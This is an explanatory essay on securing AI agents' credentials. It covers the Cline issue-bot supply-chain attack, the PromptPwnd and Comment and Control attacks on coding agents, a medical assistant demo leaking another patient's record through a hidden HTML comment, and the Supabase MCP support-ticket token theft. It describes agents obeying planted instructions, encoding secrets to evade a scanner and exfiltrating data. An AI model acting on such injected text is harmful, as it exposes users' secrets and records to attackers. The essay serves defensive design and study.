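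Likhith reported that people and automated systems had downloaded version 2.3.0 about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. The grith.ai headline described these downloads as 4,000 developers' machines, but one build server that reinstalls the program on every run can account for many downloads. Microsoft's threat researchers saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. None of these sources gives a count of affected machines.

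### The same flaw in other products

On 4 December 2025, 17 days before Cline's bot went live, the security firm Aikido published *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's study of the same mistake. Daelman describes workflows that put outsiders' text into prompts for Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. The study also names the setting that Cline used to open its bot to everyone and calls it "extremely dangerous".

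Aikido's main example was Google's project for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Its workflow put the title and body of each issue into the prompt through environment variables, which stop the shell from running the text as a command but do not stop the model from reading it as an instruction. The agent had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. Its tools could do little more than print text and view, edit or comment on issues, but anything it wrote in an issue became public. In a private copy with test credentials, Aikido got the agent to write its secrets into the issue. Google fixed the flaw within four days.

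Attacks on the other products required less common settings. Codex, like Claude Code, normally does not run for people without write permission, and an attack could work only if an operator weakened both this protection and a second one. GitHub's AI Inference became dangerous when an operator connected it to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources.

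In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, a set of attacks that worked on products from three large vendors. The table draws on Guan's post, republished as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), and on the vendors' responses as reported there and in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code.

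| Product | Location of the injected text | Secrets exposed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic key, GitHub token | Blocked one command and expanded the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini key | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Two GitHub tokens, a Copilot token and a job code | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring restrictions |

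The Copilot attack is the most informative, because GitHub had added three protections outside the model. It removed secrets from the environment of the commands the agent ran, scanned outgoing changes for secrets, and used a firewall to block most network connections. But the secrets remained in the memory of neighbouring processes, where the commands could read them. The agent encoded the secrets to hide them from the scanner, then sent them out through GitHub, which the firewall had to allow.

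Guan argues that the fixes left the cause in place because the agents still read outsiders' text on the machine that holds the secrets. Blocking one command is a weak fix because other commands reveal the same data. Anthropic rated the flaw critical but told Guan that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". All three companies paid Guan, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none published a security advisory, so people running older versions may not have known of the risk.

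To measure how common the pattern is, Wang and colleagues built a program that traces text from issues and pull requests through a workflow, and ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI components. It flagged 519, and the researchers read each one and judged 496 exploitable. They did not run an attack against every workflow, and many of the possible effects were mild, such as a wrong label on an issue. One of the 496 belonged to OpenAI's Codex project, which put issue titles and bodies into a prompt and let anyone trigger the job. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 4,174 GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack, including one based on a Google template that already labelled the outsider's text as untrusted.

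### Moving untrusted text to a lower role

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers never to put untrusted variables in developer messages and to pass them in user messages instead, where they have less influence.

Isbarov and colleagues tested how much this helps by giving coding agents the same malicious instructions at two levels of authority. Many projects contain a file of standing instructions for agents, such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads as if the operator had written it. A workflow that copies an outsider's pull request onto the build machine may also load the outsider's version of that file. The researchers put the malicious instructions in this file in one test and in the pull request's description in the other. They ran both tests on real GitHub workflows in temporary projects, using one attack that tried to steal a token and another that tried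 to make a code reviewer overlook a security flaw.

Seven of the nine models obeyed both attacks when the instructions were in the file, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. Of the 14 combinations of model and attack that succeeded, ten failed when the same instructions were in the pull request's description instead.

So the lower role blocked most of these attacks but not all. The test was small, with five runs of each attack, and no successes in five runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. The result also depends on the platform. When the researchers repeated the Claude token theft on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the description worked in all five runs, although it had never worked on GitHub or GitLab, a similar code-hosting service. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate users' text from the operator's, but they did not check.

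In Cline's bot, the issue title was probably already in a user message, where OpenAI advises putting untrusted input, so following that advice would have changed nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed the title, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 resisted all four attacks that Isbarov and colleagues made through issues and pull requests. The difference may be that Khan used the title to request a routine installation, and it appeared among Cline's own instructions, while an open request for a token looks suspicious.

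Moving the issue title to a user message can't remove the risk, partly because models often misread roles and partly because user messages still have the authority to give instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest delivering the title as a tool result instead, which has no authority by default. The workflow would give the agent only the issue's number, and the agent would fetch the text itself with a restricted command. This is better, but the agent still has to read the issues to sort them, and Daelman found that workflows open to everyone could almost always leak a powerful GitHub token even when Claude had fetched the outsider's text itself.

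### Fixed outputs and limits on who may start the agent

OpenAI also recommends structured outputs, which force a model's answer into a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. If a model only has to label issues as "bug", "question" or "feature request", and the next program accepts nothing else, an injected instruction can at worst produce the wrong label. Wang and colleagues found 496 exploitable workflows, and in 419 of them the attacker's influence reached a later script through the model's answer, so strict formats could help many operators.

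The format has to be narrow, because a free-text field inside a structured answer can still contain an attacker's instructions or a stolen key. Even an answer in a narrow format can be wrong. In the code-review attack, the outsider's file contained an instruction not to flag a certain kind of comparison, and the model missed the flaw. The verdict would still have been valid in a format that allows only "approve" or "reject". A fixed format would not have protected Cline either, because its bot could run the attacker's code before it gave any answer.

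OpenAI warns that structured outputs and isolation reduce the risk but do not fully remove it. Its guidance also tells developers to let a person confirm every operation that an agent performs through MCP tools. For a bot like Cline's, that would work against its purpose, which was to save maintainers the work of a first response.

Operators can also limit who may start the agent. Wang and colleagues found an explicit check on the caller's identity in only 21 of the 1,033 components they examined. Claude Code Action's default setting would have kept strangers from starting Cline's agent, but most people who report bugs are strangers. As a compromise, operators can have a maintainer review and approve each issue before the agent starts. The Copilot attack gets past this check because the maintainer who assigned the issue to the agent could not see the hidden comment.

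### Limits in the build system

The build system was a better place to stop the Cline attack, because limits set there hold whatever the model outputs. Khan first recommended removing the bot's ability to run arbitrary commands and edit files, leaving it only file reading and the few GitHub commands it needed. Rizwan agrees, writing that giving shell access to a model that reads untrusted input is equivalent to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

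Isbarov and colleagues tested several such limits on agents that review pull requests, counting how many of nine attacks still succeeded and how many of five ordinary reviews the agent could still complete.

| Measure | Ordinary reviews completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Keep the GitHub token out of the downloaded project files | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
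| Delete text files that agents may load as instructions | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All three | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| All three, and accept only trusted authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The first measure takes one line of configuration and had no downside in these tests. Restricting the tools stopped the thefts that relied on shell commands, but it could not stop an attacker from persuading a reviewer to overlook a flaw or from running up the operator's bill for the model. The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks because all nine attacks came from outsiders, whom the agent refused to serve.

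Khan's second recommendation was to keep caches out of any job that holds publishing credentials. Cline has done this. GitHub has since changed its cache service for all users, so that workflows started by events that need no write permission can read the main branch's cache but not write to it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Opening an issue should count as such an event, so this restriction would have blocked the attack on Cline at the cache step even if the model had followed the instructions in the issue title.

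Cline also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release only from an identified workflow and gives it a temporary credential. Likhith reports that earlier releases had already used this method. It did not stop the 17 February release, because npm still accepted the old token. Trusted publishing also does not make a shared cache safe. Akamai describes a 2026 attack on the software project TanStack that started with an ordinary workflow error and needed no AI agent. A stranger's pull request poisoned the cache, and a release job later ran the planted code. The job had no stored npm token to steal, so the code took temporary tokens from the machine's memory and exchanged them for the right to publish.

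The third recommendation was to publish nightly versions under a separate name and identity, so that a stolen nightly token could harm only the people who had chosen to test those versions. Rizwan's list of completed changes does not include it.

All these measures work because a bot that sorts issues doesn't need release credentials, so an operator can put them out of its reach. But an assistant that answers questions from a database needs a credential for that database.

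## A medical assistant that reads other patients' records

The security firm Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show how an agent can disclose records that its user has no right to see. A logged-in patient asked for another patient's history by number and received it, without using injection or a stolen password. The assistant's code read the database with the application's own access, which covered every patient, and never checked that the requested number belonged to the logged-in patient.

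### What a stricter system prompt stopped

Quarkslab wrote the application, FailMed AI, as a demonstration, using an AI coding tool. It runs on Claude 3 Haiku, a March 2024 model that is far weaker than current ones. The test user, John Doe, is patient 1.

The model has one tool, which takes a patient number and returns that patient's record. Users must log in to chat, so the server can identify the user making each request. But the tool's code receives only the patient number from the model, and it looks up the record without any check.

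The first system message described the assistant's job and the tool. With this message, John Doe could read another patient's data just by asking. Quarkslab then added a sentence that limited the model to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed.

Next, Quarkslab sent the assistant a web page that looked like a diabetes study. The page's code contained a comment, which a browser would not display, worded as a system note requesting everything about patient 2. The model fetched and printed the record despite the stricter system message.

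The new sentence had another weakness. The system message, as Quarkslab prints it, doesn't include the logged-in patient's number, so the model had little to compare a requested number with. An operator could add the number, and a current model might well ignore the hidden comment. But better wording or a better model would change only how often the model proposes the wrong call, because the tool would return any record the model requested. Quarkslab doesn't report how often each attack worked.

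### Taking the patient's identity from the login session

When John Doe logs in, the server checks his password and stores his patient number in a session. With every request, the browser sends a cookie that identifies the session. Nothing in the chat can change the patient number in the session.

The number in a tool call is much less reliable, because anyone who wrote part of the conversation or an uploaded file may have influenced it. The number can show which record somebody wants, but not who that person is.

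Quarkslab offers two repairs. In one, the tool compares the patient number supplied by the model with the one in the session and returns an error if they differ. In the other, the tool takes no patient number and always fetches the logged-in patient's record. After repairing the tool, Quarkslab went back to the weaker system message and tried the hidden comment again, and the tool rejected the request.

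Removing the patient number is the safer fix when patients use the assistant, because it leaves no comparison for a programmer to get wrong. A doctor with forty patients needs an assistant that takes the patient number as an argument, so the code must check whether this doctor may read this patient's record. The doctor's identity still has to come from the session. This check uses the same pair of user and target as the formal condition for a confused deputy.

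Both repairs leave the application with access to the whole database, so every tool has to include the check. If a programmer adds a tool for prescriptions and forgets the check, that tool will return anyone's prescriptions. With a user-scoped credential, the service that stores the records can check each request itself and reject those for other patients' records, even if the tool omits the check.

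### Exchanging the patient's token

Applications commonly obtain user-scoped credentials through OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to a user's account without the user's password. An authorization server identifies the user and issues an access token, which the program presents to a service.

The patient's first token is meant for the assistant's application, not for the records service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define a way to exchange it for one that the records service should accept. Developers often call this an on-behalf-of exchange. In a hospital, it could work as follows:

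1. Patient 1 logs in. The hospital's authorization server gives the application an access token that identifies patient 1 as its subject and the application as its audience, which is the service meant to accept it.
2. The model proposes a call to fetch a medical history. The application's code contacts the authorization server and proves its own identity with a secret that the model never sees.
3. The code presents the patient's token as the subject token and a second token, which identifies the assistant, as the actor token. It also specifies the records service as the target and asks for a scope, which is a named kind of access, such as reading medical histories.
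4. The authorization server validates both tokens and applies the hospital's policy. The patient's token can include a "may_act" entry that identifies who may act for the patient, and the server can refuse anyone else.
5. The authorization server issues a new token, and the code presents it to the records service with the request.

| Part of the new token | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient 1 | The records service can apply patient 1's permissions |
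| Actor | The medical assistant | Logs can show that an agent acted for the patient |
| Audience | The records service | Other services should reject the token |
| Scope | Read medical histories | The token does not permit changes to a record |
| Expiry | 60 seconds after issue | A stolen copy soon stops working |

The 60-second lifetime comes from one of the examples in RFC 8693. Another example uses an hour, and each organisation sets its own limit.

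The actor token is optional, but without it the exchange can only produce impersonation, in which the new token identifies the patient alone and the records service can't distinguish the assistant from the patient. If the request includes an actor token, the authorization server can issue a delegation token that identifies both. Delegation suits a hospital better because an investigator can later tell which records the patient looked up and which the assistant fetched. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action of an agent to a human and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow both and also keep the agent within the authority that human delegated.

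An assistant may pass the job to a second agent, which exchanges the token again. The new token can list the earlier actor inside the entry for the current one. Under the standard, services must ignore earlier actors when they decide on access, so the list is useful for an audit but can't be grounds for refusing access. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards also lack a consistent way to represent delegation relationships across token formats or to classify the type of actor. Its proposal to fill this gap is still a draft.

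An application can also end up with more access than it intended if it asks for several things at once. If *S* is the set of scopes in a request and *T* is the set of target services, the token's requested rights are

S × T = {(s, t) : s ∈ S, t ∈ T}.

Suppose the assistant needs to read medical histories and write to the appointment calendar. If it requests the scopes "read" and "write" for both services in one token, it also requests write access to medical histories. Two separate token exchanges, one for each service, avoid this.

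The exchange happens only once, so cancelling the patient's original token does not necessarily cancel the new one. If the patient logs out, the new token might still work until it expires, which could be within a minute if it has a 60-second lifetime or the next morning if it lasts a day.

### The medical request under each credential

As with the employee's request for the salary list, the outcome of John Doe's request for patient 2's history depends on which credential the tool uses. With a service credential, the records service returns the history unless the tool's code blocks the request. With a user-scoped credential, the service refuses because the token's subject is patient 1 and the request is for patient 2's history.

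The refusal depends on checking that pair. A records service that checked only the scope would return patient 2's medical history, because the scope permits reading medical histories. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists treating a token's scopes as sufficient, without further authorization logic on the server, as a common mistake.

The table assumes that the records service checks the pair, the tool's code does no checking, and the model proposes the call in every case.

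| Call the model proposes | With a service credential | With a user-scoped credential |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 requests patient 2's history | Returned | Refused |
| Hidden text in patient 1's file requests patient 2's history | Returned | Refused |
| Hidden text in patient 1's file requests patient 1's history | Returned | Returned |
| Hidden text switches a doctor's request to another of the doctor's own patients | Returned | Returned |

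In the last two rows, the user is entitled to the record but didn't ask for it. A user-scoped credential doesn't stop an injection from using the user's rights, as with the injected email in the employee's inbox. Those rights may be very broad if the user is an administrator.

### MCP's rules on passing tokens

Many agents reach their tools through MCP. An MCP client in the agent's application sends requests to an MCP server, which offers the tools and often calls another company's service to run them. The current revision of the standard, its fifth release, came out on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

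Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to specify the MCP server when requesting a token. The server must reject any token that was not issued for it. If the server calls another service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to pass on the client's token. The server must use a separate token from that service's authorization server.

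Passing on a user's token is forbidden, even though the aim is to preserve the user's identity, because a token that works at several services lets anyone who compromises one of them use it at the others. Forwarding can also make the logs misleading, because the final service may record a different identity from that of the server that sent the request. If a server accepts tokens without checking them, a thief can send stolen ones through it.

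Token exchange is compatible with the ban because the MCP server sends the patient's token to an authorization server, not to the records service. The authorization server issues a new token with the records service as its audience and the patient still as its subject.

The ban doesn't guarantee this outcome, though, because it doesn't specify whose rights the second token must carry. An MCP server could comply with the ban and still obtain its own token that can read every patient's record. The specification separately requires the server to prevent data from reaching unauthorized parties, but leaves the method to the server's programmers.

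Authorization is also optional in MCP. Its OAuth rules apply to servers that clients reach over HTTP. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment, such as a setting the user fills in. MCP does not determine how much access those credentials give.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made it easier to repeat the old mistake of treating an identifier as proof of identity. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) explains that the revision removed sessions so that operators could spread requests over many machines. A server that needs to remember something, such as a half-finished booking, now gives the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Anyone who guesses or obtains the handle could take over another user's booking. MCP's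 guide forbids servers to treat the handle as proof of identity and recommends storing the booking under both the handle and a user ID taken from the verified token. FailMed needed the same protection for its patient numbers.

### Confused deputies in MCP proxy servers

An MCP proxy server connects many clients to another company's service. The July specification warns of a confused-deputy attack that exploits how such servers handle users' consent and requires no mistake by a model.

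Suppose a proxy gives AI applications access to an online calendar. The calendar company identifies the proxy by one fixed client ID, whichever application is using it. A patient connects an assistant through the proxy and approves access. The calendar company then stores a cookie in the patient's browser recording that the patient has approved this client ID.

The attacker registers a malicious application with the proxy and gives a reply address that the attacker controls. The patient clicks a link that starts a new authorization request. The calendar company finds the cookie and skips its consent page. It sends the proxy an authorization code, a temporary code that a program can exchange for a token. The proxy then creates its own code for the malicious application and sends it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges that code for a token for the proxy and can then use the calendar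 as the patient.

The proxy has legitimate access, and the attack lets an application the patient never approved use that access. To prevent this, the specification requires a proxy with a fixed client ID to get the user's consent for every newly registered application before contacting the other company. The Model Context Protocol guide also requires the consent page to show the application's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the reply.

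The attack requires a proxy that lets applications register themselves automatically. The July revision deprecates this kind of registration but keeps it for compatibility. The attack still applies to some proxies, according to Model Context Protocol's updated guidance.

### Credentials within reach of the agent's code

A check inside a tool can't protect the database if the agent can get the tool's credential and contact the database directly. Agents that run code can sometimes do this. Suppose the hospital lets its assistant plot blood-test results in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and gives the sandbox access to the patient database. A program in the sandbox could then query the database without calling Quarkslab's repaired tool.

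*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes a similar danger that Sergio Garcia of the security firm BeyondTrust found in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for building and running agents. AgentCore's Python software kit includes a function that installs extra packages in the sandbox. The function put the package's name into a shell command without fully checking it, so a crafted name could make the sandbox run additional commands. If the customer had attached an AWS role to the sandbox, those commands could obtain the role's temporary credentials and use its permissions.

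An untrusted package name became a command because the function did not reliably separate names from commands. The command could then obtain the role's credentials because any program in the sandbox could reach them. Smith quotes an analyst who says the sandbox held as designed, but a sandbox can't protect credentials from a command when both are inside it.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) attributes the first flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden input. AWS replaced the check in April 2026, but Garcia bypassed the new one. The July fix made the shell treat each name as text, much as a parameterised query does for a database. AWS (2026) advised customers who could not upgrade to keep untrusted or model-generated input out of the function, which is hard to do when an agent chooses its own packages.

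The July fix closes the route through package names, but giving the sandbox a powerful role is still unsafe. An injected instruction might cause the agent to write a harmful program, which would run in the same sandbox. GitHub's Copilot agent had a comparable problem because processes running alongside its commands held secrets in memory. A safer design gives the sandbox no role, or one with very few permissions, and keeps the database credential in a separate process that accepts only specific requests.

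### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate service that holds the powerful credentials and gives an agent temporary ones when needed. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman describes a proposed design with two parts. One part decides whether to grant a request but has no access to credentials, so an attacker who compromises it gets none. The other creates credentials only after receiving a signed approval from the first, and compromising this second part doesn't let an attacker approve requests.

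Hartman gives the example of an agent that monitors a company's computers. It reads performance figures from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket if something looks wrong and notifies the on-call staff. Without a broker, the agent holds long-lived credentials for all four services. If a broker is used, the agent first proves its identity and requests access to the performance figures. The broker checks the request against policy and the agent's usual behaviour, then issues a read-only token that lasts 60 seconds. The agent must make a new request before it can query the database.

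The broker also ties each token to a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent, so a stolen token doesn't work without the key. It can plant fake credentials among the real ones. No legitimate task needs them, so if anyone tries to use one, the broker revokes everything the agent holds and alerts the security team.

An attacker who takes over the agent through an injection during the first step can have it ask the broker for the next token, because the policy already permits the agent to use all four services. Hartman argues that the attacker would get only the token for performance figures, since the other credentials do not exist yet, but that is true of an attacker who merely copies the token. The broker might detect unusual behaviour or require a person's approval, but requests that resemble the agent's normal work could still get through. Binding tokens to a key also helps little if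 the attacker's code runs where the agent can use the key.

A broker can also remain a confused deputy. Hartman describes the broker's decision as based on the agent's identity, the target service, the scope, past behaviour and risk, but doesn't mention the user. If the medical assistant's broker checked only those, it could approve a token for patient 2's record at patient 1's request. The broker also needs the requesting patient's identity, which it could get through token exchange, one of the standards the design builds on.

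Collecting credentials in one place has its own risk. Hartman describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to route requests to AI models and that stores keys for dozens of services. The attackers harvested credentials affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman cites the attack as a reason to replace long-lived credentials with temporary ones. Brokers carry the same risk, because they have to store long-lived secrets for any service that doesn't support temporary tokens.

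### The costs of narrower credentials

Narrow credentials can mean more interruptions for users. When a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client lacks a scope, the server can refuse the call and specify the missing scope, and the client then asks for a new token. This process, called step-up authorization, may require the user's approval. People who get too many of these requests may start to approve them without reading, which is known as consent fatigue. Asking for every scope at the start is no better, because users decline long lists of permissions, according to MCP's guide. The guide recommends that servers ask for a few related scopes together, which reduces interruptions but grants some access before the agent needs it.

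Under MCP, when a client requests more scopes, it should include those it requested earlier. This keeps the agent from losing a permission halfway through a job, but over a long job the token can grow to cover everything the agent has needed. An operator can limit this growth by starting a new authorization for each task.

The hospital can avoid most of these prompts because it runs both the assistant and the records service. Its authorization server can exchange tokens under a fixed policy without asking the patient each time. Hartman's broker similarly reserves human review for riskier requests. It approves routine requests automatically, sends moderately risky ones to a person who can answer later, and holds dangerous ones until a person approves them with a second proof of identity.

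Background jobs, such as a nightly check for new test results, are harder because there may be no user present to log in or approve anything. Jones and colleagues allow an exchange to return a refresh token, which a program can use to get new access tokens after the user has left. The hospital would then have to store a long-lived credential for each patient, and someone who stole them all could read almost as much as with one service credential. Separate credentials still let the hospital revoke one patient's access without affecting the others, and an error in one patient's job doesn't automatically expose another patient's record.

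The July revision of MCP clarified how clients can request refresh tokens, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as useful for long-running work. Soria Parra and Delimarsky, MCP's lead maintainers, acknowledge that its authorization still assumes a person will approve access in a browser. They plan to standardise how an agent proves its own identity, acts for an absent user and delegates narrower authority to other agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) adds that one agent may alternate between working independently and acting for a user. Such an agent needs both its own credentials and the user's, and its code has to choose the right ones each time, as Tymshare's compiler had to.

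The service an agent connects to is often the main limit on how narrowly the agent's access can be restricted. OAuth lets each service define its own scopes, and a service may offer "read files" but not "read this file". An agent that needs one file then gets access to all the user's files. A broker can refuse to issue the token or check each request, but it can't create a finer permission than the service supports. Some services have no separate user accounts, only a single key for the whole application. The operator must then enforce each user's limits in its own code or through database rules that control who can read which rows. The database rules don't protect anything if the application's key bypasses them.

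## Supabase and the key that bypasses row-level security

In July 2025 the AI security company General Analysis showed that a customer's support ticket could make a developer's coding agent reveal private access tokens. The agent used a database role that bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about who may read which rows. General Analysis built the setup itself. Two months later Supabase, which hosts this kind of database, knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

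### The support ticket and the private tokens

Supabase runs databases on PostgreSQL, an open-source database program. Its MCP server gives an agent tools to list a project's tables and run SQL on them. The demonstration used a customer-support system with three tables, which Tansive lists as support_tickets, support_messages and integration_tokens. No customer should see the integration_tokens table, which held keys for other services.

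*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a possible attack on a developer using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets. One ticket contains a message from the attacker that tells the agent to read the tokens table and post the contents as a new message in the same ticket. The agent reads the tokens with one query and inserts them into `support_messages` with another. The attacker can then read the tokens by opening the ticket.

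The agent treated text in a customer's message as instructions, and nothing checked whether the developer had asked for the tokens. The queries then ran as service_role, Supabase's administrative role, which bypasses row-level security. The database accepted them because no rule kept an agent listing tickets out of the tokens table.

### How row-level security limits a query

PostgreSQL makes two checks before it lets a role use a table. Grants determine whether the role may perform an operation, such as reading or inserting, on the table. Row-level security policies then determine which rows the operation covers. Supabase's *Row Level Security* likens a policy to a WHERE clause (the part of an SQL query that selects rows) that the database adds to every query. A policy for support messages might compare the logged-in customer's ID with the customer ID stored in each row.

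Let *Q* be the rows a query asks for and *P(u)* the rows that the policies let user *u* read. If the user's role has the necessary grant, the database returns

Q ∩ P(u).

A query run as `service_role` returns every row it matches, regardless of row-level security policies. In PostgreSQL, a role with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypasses row-level security, and `service_role` has that attribute.

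Suppose the support system has two customers, Ana and Ben, and contains these rows:

| Table | Customer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| support_messages | Ana | A complaint about an invoice |
| support_messages | Ben | A question, followed by instructions to the agent |
| integration_tokens | None | Token for the email service |
| integration_tokens | None | Token for the payment service |

The developer has turned on row-level security for both tables. A policy lets customers read and add messages in their own tickets. The tokens table has no policy, so customers can't read anything in it.

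### The same queries under three credentials

The results of the injected queries depend on the credential:

| Credential | Read all messages | Read all tokens | Add a message to Ben's ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service key | Ana's and Ben's | Both | Allowed |
| Read-only key | Ana's and Ben's | Both | Refused |
| Ben's user-scoped key | Ben's only | None | Allowed |

The read-only key returns as much data as the service key because read-only access restricts only writing. Supabase can run queries as a role called supabase_read_only_user, and a review on Glama reports that the MCP server's read-only mode uses this role. PostgreSQL blocks the role from writing, which is more reliable than filtering queries for forbidden words. But Supabase gave the role permission to read all data and exempted it from row-level security.

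A query made with Ben's user-scoped key returns no tokens only if the developer has set up the database correctly. If row-level security is off for a table, any role with a grant on that table can access every row. Views, which are saved queries that work like tables, are another common gap. By default, a view runs with its creator's rights, so a view of the tokens table could expose every token to any role allowed to read the view.

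If a backend includes a customer's access token in a request, the request runs under that customer's policies, even if the program started with a secret administrative key. In this case, it is hard to decide whose limits to apply. Unlike the patient using the medical assistant, the developer was presumably entitled to read the whole database, so this case doesn't meet Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy. The tokens would also have been exposed through a credential with all of the developer's rights.

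The agent therefore needs fewer rights than its user. The developer could create a role that can read support messages but has no grant on the tokens table. A stricter option, which follows the rule David C relays, would be to process each ticket with the rights of the customer who wrote it. Ben's instructions could then expose only data that Ben can already see. That would work for answering Ben's question, but not for investigating a fault that affects every customer.

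### Why read-only access can still leak secrets

Read-only access would have stopped the demonstrated attack at its last step, because the agent could not have added the message. It would also have prevented an injected instruction from deleting or changing data. But the agent would still have read the tokens, and a coding agent usually has tools besides the database.

One of those tools may fetch web pages. An injected instruction could make the agent request a page on the attacker's server with a token in the address, which the server would record. An image that the editor loads automatically or a link that the developer clicks works the same way. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the ways of passing data out "almost limitless". The agent might also have a second MCP server that can post on a public website.

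According to older instructions reproduced in Archestra's *Connect Supabase to your AI assistants*, read-only mode once covered only Supabase's two database tools, and not others such as those that create projects. Supabase has since extended it to every tool that makes changes, including the one that deploys small programs to its servers. This helps because such a program could publish whatever the agent had put in it. The setting does not affect tools that the agent gets from elsewhere.

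### The lethal trifecta

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", says an agent has the "lethal trifecta" if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out.

The demonstration had all three, since the tokens were private, the tickets contained outsiders' text, and the attacker could read new messages in the ticket. Willison points out that in most attacks of this kind the user has combined several MCP servers, whereas Supabase's server provided all three on its own.

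The test is useful because a developer can apply it without estimating how well a model resists injections. Removing any one part prevents this kind of theft, but it is hard to block every route for sending data out, since any tool that can make a web request provides one. According to Willison, vendors usually fixed the flaw in their own products by blocking the specific route the attacker had used, but they can't do that for a user who combines tools from different sources.

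The trifecta covers only data theft. A ticket that makes an agent delete every other ticket does harm without sending anything to the attacker. An agent with write access but no private data or external channel does not meet the trifecta's conditions, but it could still destroy the contents of a database.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test and covers some of this damage. It says that until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

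- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work without a person's approval or another reliable check, unless it starts a new session with an empty context.

Properties B and C in Meta's rule are broader than their counterparts in the trifecta. An agent that reads tickets and can delete rows in a company's live database has all three of Meta's properties, even if it can't contact anyone outside the company. Supabase's server with the service key also had all three, so the rule would have required supervision.

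The developer could bring the support system within the rule by removing A, B or C. Removing A could mean letting the agent read only text written by staff, but it could then no longer read tickets. Removing B could mean using a test database with invented customers and no working tokens. Removing C would require read-only mode and control over every other tool that can send data out. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

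Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram as labelling every pair of properties "Safe". That label is too reassuring, because an agent with A and C can still send spam or damage something its owner had not classed as sensitive. Meta is more careful in the text of the proposal, where it says the rule aims to prevent the most serious consequences of injection and does not replace least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access it needs. Meta also acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user approves a warning without reading it.

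The limit to one session is another weakness, because an agent may copy a customer's text into an internal table that an agent in a later session reads as trusted data. Meta's example of an internal coding agent deals with this by tracking who wrote each piece of data and filtering out data from untrusted authors. A company would need similar records for every table where customers' text might end up.

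Neither test checks whether the person using the agent is entitled to what it returns. An agent could pass both and still give the whole payroll to any employee who asks, because the request contains no text from an outsider. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) addresses this by telling security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

Both tests also treat access to private data as a yes-or-no property. A key that reads only support messages counts the same as one that reads the whole database, although the first could not have exposed the tokens. A developer who can't remove any of the three properties can still make an attack much less harmful by limiting what the key can access.

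### Supabase's response

A Supabase engineer who worked on the MCP server responded to the demonstration within days. The engineer wrote that a few weeks earlier the company had started wrapping query results in text that discouraged the model from following instructions inside them, and had begun recommending read-only mode in its documentation. It had also added tests that the attack did not work on weaker models. The engineer said the published attacks stopped working after these changes, even with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, but called the changes mitigations and not a cure. The engineer gave no success rates.

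The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for reporting security flaws and had not answered its messages. If so, Supabase had less chance to warn its users before publication, though this doesn't affect whether the attack worked.

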